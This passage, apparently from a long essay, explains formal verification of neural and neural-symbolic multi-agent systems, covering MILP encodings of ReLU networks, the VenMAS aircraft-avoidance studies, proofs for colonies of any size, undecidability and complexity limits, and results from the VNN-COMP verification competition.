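When δ is 1, x must be at least z and at most z, so it equals z, and z cannot be negative. When δ is 0, x must be 0, and z cannot be positive. The solutions are exactly the points on the ReLU's graph, so the method can be sound and complete, apart from a small rounding tolerance in the solver. A set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP.

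Solvers typically start by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow some impossible values of x, in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and a straight line joining its two ends. If this looser program has no solution, neither does the exact one. Otherwise, the solver may examine the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, although a solver can often discard many of them at once.

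VenMAS reduces the work by calculating the bounds l and u beforehand. If l is at least 0, x always equals z, and if u is at most 0, x is always 0, so neither case needs a δ. These bounds depend on the range of starting states, so narrow ranges are much easier to check.

Simple interval arithmetic often makes the bounds wider than necessary. If v lies between 0 and 1, then v + 1 lies between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats these ranges as unrelated, so it concludes that (v + 1) − v lies between 0 and 2, although the difference is always 1. The 2021 version of VenMAS avoids some of this widening by carrying formulas through the network along with the ranges.

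The programmed rules also become constraints, which can require 0-or-1 variables. For example, when the previous advice is uncertain, choosing among an adviser's nine networks can require nine such variables.

### One car, then two

A simple imaginary car can illustrate the whole method. The car perceives p = ReLU(d − 1), where d is the gap ahead. If p is at most 3, the car stops immediately. Otherwise, it moves forward 2 units. The starting gap is between 4.5 and 6, and the specification requires the gap to stay at least 1.

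The table follows this car towards a fixed obstacle, and then towards an identical car coming the other way.

| | One car, fixed obstacle | Two cars approaching each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting gap, d₀ | 4.5 to 6 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Input to the ReLU, d₀ − 1 | 3.5 to 5, so the ReLU is on | 3.5 to 5, so the ReLU is on |
| Action | move 2 | both move 2 |
| Next gap, d₁ | 2.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
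| Input to the ReLU, d₁ − 1 | 1.5 to 3, so the ReLU is on | −0.5 to 1, so the ReLU is undecided |
| Percept, p₁ | 1.5 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Action | stop | both stop |
| Final gap, d₂ | 2.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |

When the obstacle is fixed, the bounds determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive and the outcome of every decision. The gap never falls below 2.5, which proves the specification without a solver.

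With two cars, the gap shrinks by 4 in the first step, and the range for d₁ − 1 then includes both negative and positive numbers. The ReLU needs a δ, with l = −0.5 and u = 1. Both cars perceive the same gap, so one copy of the ReLU is enough when working by hand. The program for finding a failure after two steps is:

- 4.5 ≤ d₀ ≤ 6
- d₁ = d₀ − 4
- z = d₁ − 1
- p₁ ≥ 0
- p₁ ≥ z
- p₁ ≤ δ
- p₁ ≤ z + 0.5(1 − δ)
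- δ is 0 or 1
- d₂ = d₁
- d₂ ≤ 0.999

One solution is d₀ = 4.5, d₁ = d₂ = 0.5, z = −0.5, p₁ = 0 and δ = 0. It is a counterexample because two cars that start 4.5 apart end up 0.5 apart. Every starting distance below 5 leads to a failure.

The last constraint uses 0.999 because solvers of this kind accept "at most" but not "less than". With d₂ ≤ 1, the solver could return a start at 5, which leaves a gap of exactly 1 and meets the specification. Using 0.999 avoids that false alarm but misses failures between 0.999 and 1. Akintunde and colleagues avoid the problem by stating specifications with a strict inequality. A requirement to be more than 100 feet apart fails when the separation is 100 feet or less, which a solver can handle directly.

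The cars were already too close when they perceived the new gap, so the undecided ReLU did not cause the failure. But it does make the verifier split the starts into two cases, 4.5 to 5 and 5 to 6. Both cases lead to the same action here, but in a larger network they might produce different advice and send the aircraft in different directions.

The counterexample also suggests a repair, which is to make each car stop when p is at most 4. Cars that start up to 5 apart then never move, and cars that start further apart finish more than 1 apart. The bounds now determine whether each ReLU is active. But the initial percept can be anywhere between 3.5 and 5, and that range no longer determines whether the cars stop, so the undecided case is now in the programmed rule instead of the network.

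### One large program or many small ones

Unlike the cars, the pilots have choices to make. To disprove that the first pilot has a strategy, the solver must find a single starting state in which every acceleration available to that pilot fails. The constraints therefore need a separate copy of the next state for each acceleration, all sharing the same starting state.

The verifier must check alternative manoeuvres from the same starting state. Suppose a driver can avoid an obstacle by braking from any gap below 5.2, or by swerving from any gap above 5. Checking the manoeuvres separately would find a counterexample to each, but there is no starting gap from which both fail, so the driver can always avoid the obstacle.

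Akintunde and colleagues built two versions of the translation. The monolithic encoding puts the whole question into one MILP, using 0-or-1 variables to select a reply where the second pilot has a choice. The compositional encoding uses a separate MILP for every possible selection, and the specification fails if any of them has a solution. Several processors can work on these programs at once and stop when one finds a failure.

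The number of programs grows quickly with the horizon. Suppose each pilot has two possible accelerations. Over one second, showing that ⟪own⟫X safe fails requires choosing one reply by the second pilot to each of the first pilot's accelerations, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 programs. Each choice of replies leaves two resulting states, and each state needs 4 programs for the following second, so two seconds require 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 programs. Three seconds require 16,384, and four require more than a billion. The specification ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe needs fewer programs, with 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 for one to four seconds.

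The monolithic encoding avoids this explosion, but its single program can have loose bounds. Akintunde and colleagues encountered this in their 2021 article, with an agent crossing a slippery three-by-three grid with two holes. The agent picks a direction but may slide to either side instead, so an attempt to move down from the centre tile may take it left or right.

The model records the agent's position with nine numbers, one per tile, where 1 marks the agent's tile and the rest are 0. The monolithic program has to cover all three destinations at once, so its bounds let the number for each of those tiles take any value from 0 to 1. These bounds allow the agent to be on all three tiles or on none. The compositional method checks each destination separately, so the agent's position is exact in each check.

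Both methods proved that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps, but the monolithic one took 3,476 seconds and the compositional one about 10. At nine steps the monolithic method exceeded its one-hour limit, while the compositional method finished in 33 seconds.

With a single VerticalCAS adviser, by contrast, the monolithic method was usually faster. For the gentler descent of 19.5 feet per second, a proof covering the next ten seconds took 0.48 seconds with the monolithic method and about 170 seconds with the compositional one. The tool could calculate tight bounds throughout, so splitting the question into many programs only added work.

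### Two aircraft, up to five seconds ahead

The two-aircraft study, published in 2020, used larger networks than the single-aircraft study. Each of the two advisers had nine networks with seven hidden layers of 45 nodes, for 315 ReLUs per network and 5,670 in all. Read literally, the monolithic encoding of ⟪own⟫X⁵ safe contains 124 copies of the rules for moving from one second to the next, with at least 78,000 ReLUs before the bounds fix any of them as active or inactive.

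In every starting state, the first aircraft was descending at 5 feet per second, the second was climbing at the same rate, and they would meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The latest advice to both pilots was "clear of conflict". Only the relative height varied, within 4-foot intervals centred on −30, 10, 50 and 90 feet, where a negative number means the second aircraft is below the first. All of these starting heights are inside the 100-foot danger zone, so the question was whether the aircraft could get out of it.

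VenMAS ran on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, with a one-hour limit for each question. The table shows how many seconds it took to decide whether ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe holds, first with the monolithic encoding and then with the compositional encoding running in parallel. A dash means VenMAS did not finish within the hour.

| Seconds ahead | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
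| 1 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.53 / 1.67 | 4.17 / 4.07 | 0.16 / 13.63 | 0.16 / 13.88 |
| 3 | 303.35 / 104.29 | 994.45 / – | 0.67 / – | 0.85 / – |
| 4 | – / – | – / – | 3.20 / – | 3.40 / – |
| 5 | – / – | – / – | 9.63 / – | 9.22 / – |

The monolithic method reached a horizon of five seconds from two of the heights in under 10 seconds of computing time, but could not reach four seconds from the other two within the hour. Results for the second specification, ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe, followed almost the same pattern.

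Akintunde and colleagues link these differences to the verdicts. From 50 and 90 feet, they suggest, the solver had to show that no failure existed, which is quick for one program with tight bounds. From −30 and 10 feet, the compositional method could stop as soon as it found a failure.

The equations of motion support part of this explanation. No acceleration in the model exceeds 11.7 feet per second squared, so aircraft that start 10 feet apart, give or take 2, can be at most 78.8 feet apart after two seconds. Both specifications must be false at that point, and the same reasoning makes them false two seconds after a start at −30 feet. But they must also be false one second after a start at 50 feet, when the separation can be at most 73.7 feet, so the explanation can apply to the 50-foot start only at later steps.

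The compositional method also wasn't always faster at −30 and 10 feet. When checking three seconds ahead from 10 feet, it failed to settle the first specification in an hour, while the monolithic method took less than 17 minutes. The number of programs seems a better guide to when the compositional method has difficulty. At three seconds, it settled ⟦int⟧X³ safe, with 128 programs, from all four heights, but settled ⟪own⟫X³ safe, with 16,384 programs, from only one.

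The geometry probably matters as well. At 50 and 90 feet, the aircraft are well separated and already moving apart, so a small difference in height is unlikely to change the advice. From 90 feet, they would leave the danger zone within two seconds even if neither pilot accelerated, and the proof mainly has to rule out advice that brings them back together. At 10 feet they are nearly level, and from −30 feet they are heading towards each other's height. In either case, a small difference in height can change which aircraft should climb, which would leave more of the networks' ReLUs undecided.

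A false verdict in this study means that, for at least one starting height, the aircraft cannot be guaranteed to leave the danger zone by the second being checked. It does not mean a collision, since at least 20 seconds remain before they meet. Likewise, a true verdict at five seconds does not cover the remaining 20.

Later tools are faster. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, reports a tenfold speedup for step-limited checks on standard test environments, including some with several agents. But its specifications describe what must happen in every run, so the speedup does not carry over directly to questions about one agent's strategy.

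### Why earlier tools could not pose the question

Tools for checking strategic questions existed before 2020. One is MCMAS, a model checker maintained by Imperial's VAS group, which accepts specifications in alternating-time temporal logic. Users describe the agents in a special programming language, and the tool represents sets of states with decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no questions. This works well when the number of states is finite.

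A neural adviser takes in real-valued heights and climb rates, so its states cannot be listed one by one. If a user rounded every height to the nearest foot and tabulated the advice, a proof about the table would not cover the heights between its entries. In the single-aircraft experiment, a table in whole feet could not have shown that the boundary was at 131.3 feet.

Verifiers for single networks can handle real numbers, but their specifications leave out the second pilot and how the first pilot's response changes the next input.

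An engineer could work around some of this. A ReLU network can represent any piecewise-linear function exactly, as Akintunde and colleagues note in the 2021 article, so the engineer could chain an adviser, the height equations and the next second's adviser into one long network and give it to an ordinary network verifier. The verifier would show whether one fixed sequence of accelerations can end with the aircraft too close together. If each of the two pilots has two choices every second, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 such sequences over five seconds. If none of them can end that way, the aircraft are safe whatever the pilots do.

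The workaround doesn't work when some sequences can fail and the question is whether the first pilot can avoid failure. As with braking and swerving, every sequence might fail from some starting height even though every height has a good choice. Answering the question requires a program that compares the choices from the same start, which VenMAS added. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for questions about strategy. For plain safety over a few seconds, the older verifiers could have done much of the checking if somebody had written the translation.

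## Proofs for any number of agents and for unlimited time

The VerticalCAS proofs cover two aircraft for a few seconds. But the designer of a robot swarm may not know how many robots will join it, and an aircraft has to stay safe for a whole flight. No finite set of tests can show that a system works for every number of agents or for unlimited time, because there is always a bigger group or a longer run to try. Proofs sometimes can, though the examples so far are very small. This is the strongest support for the third premise, that verification can establish things tests cannot.

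### A colony of any size

Parameterised verification means proving a property for every possible number of agents at once. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extended it to neural-symbolic agents in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. Every agent in their model is a copy of one template, with the same network, rules and starting state. An agent can tell which actions were performed in the last step, but not which agents performed them or how many did.

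The test case is a game about guarding a colony. Each agent starts with 3 units of health and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 units for each step it guards and regains 1 for each step it rests. If nobody guards, everyone loses 3. An agent with no health left is dead. The network takes an agent's health as input and outputs whether the agent volunteers to guard. A volunteer may then guard or rest, while any other living agent can only rest.

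Two agents cannot both last three steps. If one guards first, they have 1 and 4 units left. The healthier one must guard next, which leaves both with 2. In the third step, guarding would kill the guard, and if neither guards, both die. Three agents can take turns:

| Step | Guard | Health of A | Health of B | Health of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
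| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |

VenMAS can check a colony of any fixed size, but checking every size in turn would never end. The method therefore needs a cutoff, a size beyond which adding agents cannot change the answer.

Part of the reasoning is that an extra agent can copy an existing one. Suppose a fourth agent joins A, B and C and does whatever A does. The other agents cannot tell that two agents guarded instead of one, so A, B and C fare exactly as before. Anything that can happen to them in a small colony can therefore also happen in a larger one.

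The other part is the zero-one abstraction, a single artificial agent that stands for any number of extra agents. For each possible state, it records only whether at least one agent is in that state. After the first step of the game, the record might be "somebody has 1 unit and somebody has 4", whether the colony has ten agents or ten thousand. Since agents react only to which actions occur, this record is enough to work out what can happen next. The abstraction also adds no impossible behaviour. Each agent chooses between at most two actions, so there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of choices in k steps, and a large enough colony can have an agent following each of them.

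To prove that m chosen agents survive in every run, the verifier checks a colony of exactly m agents, then a system of m agents plus the zero-one agent. If both checks pass, the property holds for every size from m upwards. If the second check fails, some real colony and every larger one also fail. To prove that the agents survive in at least one run, the verifier finds the smallest colony that can match the abstract system for k steps. That colony's size is the cutoff, and the verifier checks every size up to it.

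Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell found that over three, four or five steps of the guarding game, a colony of two agents had no run in which both survived, but in a colony of three, any two chosen agents could survive. Three is an emergence threshold, meaning that the property holds for all colonies of three or more agents. For two steps, the threshold was two. No number of agents guarantees survival in every run, because all the volunteers may rest in the first step, and then everyone dies.

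The five-step answer took 61 seconds for two agents and 133 seconds for three. Direct checks soon took much longer as colonies grew. At three steps, a colony of six took 17.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a colony of three. The researchers give no time for six agents at four or five steps.

This experiment hardly tests the neural side of the method. The network has two hidden layers of four ReLUs, and its only input is a health score with five possible values. An engineer could replace the network with a five-row table and check the game with an older parameterised model checker for programmed agents. The theorems are more general, since they allow percepts and environments with real-valued states.

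Requiring the agents to be identical is also a serious restriction. The colony survives only if agents in the same state make different choices. If the rules fixed one action for each state, the agents would either all rest and die in the first step, or all guard, drop to 1 unit, and die in the second. Real robots can make different choices because their positions, batteries or serial numbers differ. A modeller could let each agent pick a role at the start, but would then have to allow for runs in which they all pick the same one.

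The ban on counting excludes some failures that matter in practice. The San Francisco stoppages happened because hundreds of cars requested help at once, but this model would treat them like a single car. The model also has no obvious way to represent aircraft that respond to each other's exact heights, because its agents affect one another only through a finite list of actions. Questions about strategy remain future work.

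A proof for five steps does not cover the sixth, and the threshold had already risen from two to three when the researchers added a third step. In the rotation above, the health scores after step 6 are the same as after step 3, so three agents can continue forever if the network lets them volunteer at 3 and 4 units. Finding a repeating pattern like this is one way to reason about unlimited time.

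### Why no algorithm can settle every case

A two-counter machine is a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two whole numbers, called counters, for memory. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is 0, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The last line stops the program. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it will ever reach that line.

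Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, showed that a ReLU network can carry out one step of any such program. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their new values. Subtraction is easy, since ReLU(c − 1) is exactly what the instruction requires. The network also needs switches that turn each instruction on at its own line and off elsewhere. If p is the current line, one formula that equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 at every other whole number is

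ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1).

The environment only feeds the network's outputs back in as the next inputs. The closed loop then reaches the program's final line exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. The problem is undecidable even for networks with six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

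A neural-symbolic agent can run the same loop by storing each percept in its private state and passing it back to its network. The problem also arises without neural networks. Schilling and Zimmermann mention a similar construction in which the controller is a decision tree that only compares numbers with constants.

Akintunde and colleagues had already published a proof of undecidability for agents without memory, but Hosseini and colleagues point out a mistake in it. The proof uses ReLUs to build a function that jumps from one value to another, which no finite combination of ReLUs can do. The switch above avoids this problem because it only has to be right at whole numbers, so the undecidability result still holds.

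A similar result holds for bounded values, which matters because an aircraft's height and speed cannot grow without limit as the machine's counters can. Siegelmann and Sontag had earlier proved it for networks whose values stay between 0 and 1, because a real number in that range can hold unlimited information in its digits.

Undecidability means that no tool can always finish with the right answer, but a proof about a particular system may still be possible. Safe systems are harder to verify than unsafe ones. If the environment is simple enough, a tool can search one step ahead, then two, then three, and will eventually find any failure that exists. If there is none, the search never ends, so the tool needs another way to prove that the system is safe.

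### Invariants and lassos

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leads out of. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever.

The two repaired cars from the previous section, for example, stay still when they are at most 5 apart, and a larger gap shrinks by 4 per step. No step can therefore take a gap of at least 1 below 1, so the repair works for unlimited time and for every starting gap of at least 1.

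A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state and can repeat the same loop forever. It can refute a claim that something eventually happens. The guards' rotation is a lasso that refutes the claim that the colony must eventually die out. Two repaired cars that start 4.5 units apart never move, so their run is an even shorter lasso. The repair keeps them safe, but this lasso refutes any claim that they eventually get within 3 units of each other.

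Hosseini and colleagues automated both kinds of argument. To find an invariant, their tool starts with the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable from them until a step adds nothing new. The tool's second method starts with every conceivable state and follows them all forward until only safe ones remain.

Their agents are neural rather than neural-symbolic, because a network chooses each action with no programmed rule in between. The networks are recurrent, so they carry a memory from one step to the next. The method should also work with programmed rules that can be written as linear constraints, but the experiments do not include any.

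In the first experiment, a network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The specification requires that the pole always stays within a given angle and the cart always stays near the centre. The researchers tried limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees. The tool proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units meets the specification at all four limits, taking no more than 12 seconds for each. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed at all four, and the tool found each failure in under 3 seconds.

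A single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify than two layers of 16, although the total number of units is the same. The tool proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on the 6- and 18-degree limits. The 4.5-degree proof already implies the other two, but the tool checked each limit separately. All these results assume that the cart starts at the centre with the pole upright, and they use a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

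The tool searched for lassos in a task where a network must swing a pendulum upright. The four questions it was given differed in how close to upright the pendulum had to get. When the network had two layers of ten units, the search ran out of time on three of them.

In the lunar-lander experiment, a network with two layers of 32 units lands a spacecraft in wind. The experiment checked whether the craft's tilt would be within a limit after a fixed number of steps. The table gives the range of verification times, in seconds, across three limits.

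| Steps ahead | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7,972 to 8,649 | 78 to 84 | 50 to 56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 to 2,241 | 396 to 553 |

Hosseini and colleagues report a tenfold speedup over the 2023 method, which they reach only in the first three steps, where quick estimates of the reachable states sometimes settle the question without a solver. From the fourth step onwards, the new method is between 1.3 and 4 times as fast. Ten steps also cover only a fifth of a second of flight at the simulator's standard rate of 50 steps a second.

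The last experiment had two or four agents, each with a network of two layers of eight units. They could start anywhere in a square and had to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. One specification requires the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there for a while, and the other requires it to keep coming back to one. Neither covers collisions or the other agents' landmarks. The researchers checked up to nine steps, and the time this took grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

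They report that the first specification held and the second failed. But as printed, the formula for staying at a landmark implies the formula for coming back to one, so at least one verdict or formula must be wrong. The growth in running time is probably more reliable than these verdicts.

### Chance and self-interest

The specifications so far do not distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones or describe what the agents want. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), from Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford, introduced a type of game that addresses both gaps. The agents in these games are neural-symbolic in the Imperial group's sense. They act at the same time, their actions can have random results, and each agent tries to maximise a score.

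A zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, resembles the worst-case question in the VerticalCAS study. But both pilots normally want to avoid a collision, which a worst-case analysis ignores.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) therefore also uses equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The two people in the corridor are in equilibrium if they step towards different walls, because neither then has a reason to change. There are two such equilibria, and the people may still collide if each has a different one in mind. A correlated equilibrium deals with this through a shared signal, such as a "keep right" sign.

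*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) applies the idea to the two VerticalCAS aircraft. The equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than the worst-case strategies did. But the equilibrium guarantee is weaker, because it depends on the second pilot playing the equilibrium strategy. A worst-case proof would still hold if that pilot chose badly among the permitted actions.

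A second version of the game also scored the pilots on fuel use and on their trust in the adviser. When the aircraft had two or three seconds before they met horizontally, the pilots always followed the advice. With four seconds, they ignored it 20% to 25% of the time in the equilibrium. In one such run, a pilot ignored the advice once, which saved fuel. A designer who assumed that pilots always comply would miss this behaviour.

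The software solves this game from one starting state by running the networks at every state the players could reach. It can therefore handle any kind of network, but unlike a VenMAS proof, its result does not cover a range of starting heights. With uncertainty about both pilots, four seconds of the game produced 36,639 states, and building the model took 25 minutes.

The group has also begun to model agents that cannot see everything. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, model a car whose network classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car must choose its speed from that estimate, so its strategy cannot depend on facts it cannot know. Strategies in the VerticalCAS study could. The pedestrian knows the full state of the game, which gives a worst case for the car and avoids the much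 harder problem of working out what each side believes about the other's beliefs.

### The objection that these are small games

It is fair to doubt that results about eight ReLUs or a fifth of a second of flight matter for real aircraft. The partially observable games are small too. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception* (2024), a pursuer's network outputs only which of nine cells the pursuer is in. Within a two-hour time limit, the method could only narrow the pursuer's expected score to between 5.07 and 6.07, in a game where an immediate capture is worth 100.

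*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a method that replaces communicating agents' networks with decision trees and verifies the trees. This scales better than verifying the networks directly, but a proof about a tree applies to the original network only as far as their outputs agree.

The small examples show that some claims about every group size or unlimited time can be proved, which is all the third premise requires. The result about group size also holds beyond the guarding game, because the copycat and zero-one arguments work for any template that meets the model's assumptions, including one with a very large network. Even with such a network, proving a property for every possible swarm would require checking only a limited number of small systems, if a verifier could handle even one of them.

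## How far present tools scale

In the 2020 study, VenMAS reached its one-hour time limit for half of the starting heights when checking four seconds of flight with two aircraft. Such tools may never handle a city's driverless cars or a flight that lasts for hours. The difficulty is partly mathematical, so faster computers and better programming may not remove it.

### Why the worst cases are so hard

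A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the clause "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause fails only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. In that case ReLU(y − x − z) equals 1, and in the other seven cases it equals 0. A network with one such ReLU per clause can add up the failures, so its output is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the whole puzzle. (It needs a few more ReLUs to rule out fractional inputs.)

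This kind of puzzle is called 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding solutions would lead to a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. Deciding whether a ReLU network can fail is also NP-complete. Running the network on one input quickly shows whether that input causes a failure, but finding such an input can be as hard as solving a 3-SAT puzzle. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, anyone who uses a complete verifier therefore has to accept exponential running time in the worst case.

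Questions about groups of agents are harder still. Suppose two agents take turns setting the variables of a logic puzzle, one trying to solve it and the other trying to prevent a solution. Deciding whether the first agent can force a solution is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A neural-symbolic system can simulate this game, with one agent choosing a value at each step and a network like the one above checking the result at the end. A tool that could answer every question of the form ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe could therefore solve all such games, so the verification problem is also PSPACE-hard.

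Kouvaros places step-limited questions about these systems in the complexity class coNEXPTIME, which sets an upper limit on their difficulty. One input is enough to prove that a single network fails, but proof that an agent has no working strategy has to include a reply to everything the agent might try, so it can be exponentially long. Membership in coNEXPTIME means a computer can check this evidence, once supplied, in at most exponential time.

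Two agents with two choices each per step have 1,024 possible sequences of actions over five steps and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ over 40. The agents' networks have to run at every step of each sequence. A computer that followed a billion sequences a second would need 38 million years for the 40-step case. Ten agents with two choices each have 1,024 possible combinations of actions in a single step.

Faster tools would help little, since even a verifier a thousand times as fast could check only about five steps further ahead. Designers are also putting ever larger networks into cars and robots, so the gap between what tools can check and what companies deploy could widen regardless of funding.

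A verifier may be able to answer a question even when agents have a huge number of possible action sequences, because many sequences lead to the same situation. A vehicle that gains or loses the same amount of speed every second has about a trillion possible sequences over 40 seconds, but they lead to only 10,701 combinations of speed and position. Two such vehicles have about 115 million combinations between them, which a computer can list. The reduction is smaller for real agents, because their options depend on their networks' outputs and a verifier must cover a range of starting states.

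### Estimating first and splitting later

Most leading verifiers first use bound propagation to roughly estimate what the network can output. They use branch-and-bound to look at separate cases only if that estimate is too loose.

A small example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two ReLUs compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = a + b. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

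Interval arithmetic is the estimate that takes the least computation. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so a and b are each at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound on y is too loose because a and b can't both be 2 at once: a reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and b only when x₂ is −1.

Linear bounds keep track of this connection. When z lies between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins its two ends. Using that line for both ReLUs gives

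y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU is on (its input is positive) and one where it is off.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ReLU fixed | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on a |
| a off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | none, proved |
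| a on | 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 | 3 | split on b |
| a on, b on | 2x₁ | 2 | none, proved |
| a on, b off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | none, proved |

The proof needed three final cases instead of four, because the bound for "a off" was already low enough without splitting on b. Avoiding cases this way matters far more in a network with hundreds of undecided ReLUs.

The verifier can choose among many lower bounds for each ReLU. LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU's graph. In the example, a slope of 1 for both ReLUs shows only that y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. A slope of 0 gives the exact lower bound, y ≥ 0. Modern tools adjust thousands of these slopes by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications,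 so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of cases at once.

The Imperial group's network verifier, Venus, also looks for logical links between ReLUs. If x₁ is positive in the example, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be negative, because they add up to 2x₁. So if a is off, b must be on, and the verifier can skip the case where both are off.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compete each year in VNN-COMP, where every tool receives the same networks, properties and time limits and must return a proof or a counterexample. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams took part with 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

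The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the problems came from a single set with very small networks, and without that set it solved 91%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | under 30 seconds on average | 80 of 80 |
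| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

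ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that tell a pilot which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify its properties, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 verification problems, and the competition winner solves many of them in about two seconds each.

These shares do not measure how often a verifier would succeed on a new problem, because the people who propose a set choose how hard to make it. For the vision transformers, they removed every image that a simple method could already verify. They also removed images with known counterexamples. This makes it hard to interpret the result of ACT, a tool that reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, because a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have had the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

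One experiment avoided this selection. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish on 5% of the 60,000 tasks overall, and on 14% of the tasks for the worst network. All six networks had been trained to be easier to verify, so the failure rate would probably be higher for ordinary networks.

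Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. An engineer who mainly wants to find bugs may therefore gain little from a sophisticated verifier, but the third premise depends more on proofs than on counterexamples.

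### What makes a problem hard in practice

Worst-case theory predicts these results poorly. One problem set had 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in roughly the way described above. A hundred true-or-false variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, but four tools solved all 100 puzzles, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. The hardness theorem implies that some puzzles become infeasible for any known method as they grow, but it doesn't establish which ones or at what size.

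A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 15 of the 18 VGG16 problems but only 8 of the 80 drone problems, although VGG16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters. All 8 were counterexamples, so PyRAT proved no properties of the smaller network. Some VGG16 problems change only one pixel, and such a small change leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off. The drone problems concern whether a controller remains stable across a whole region of states.

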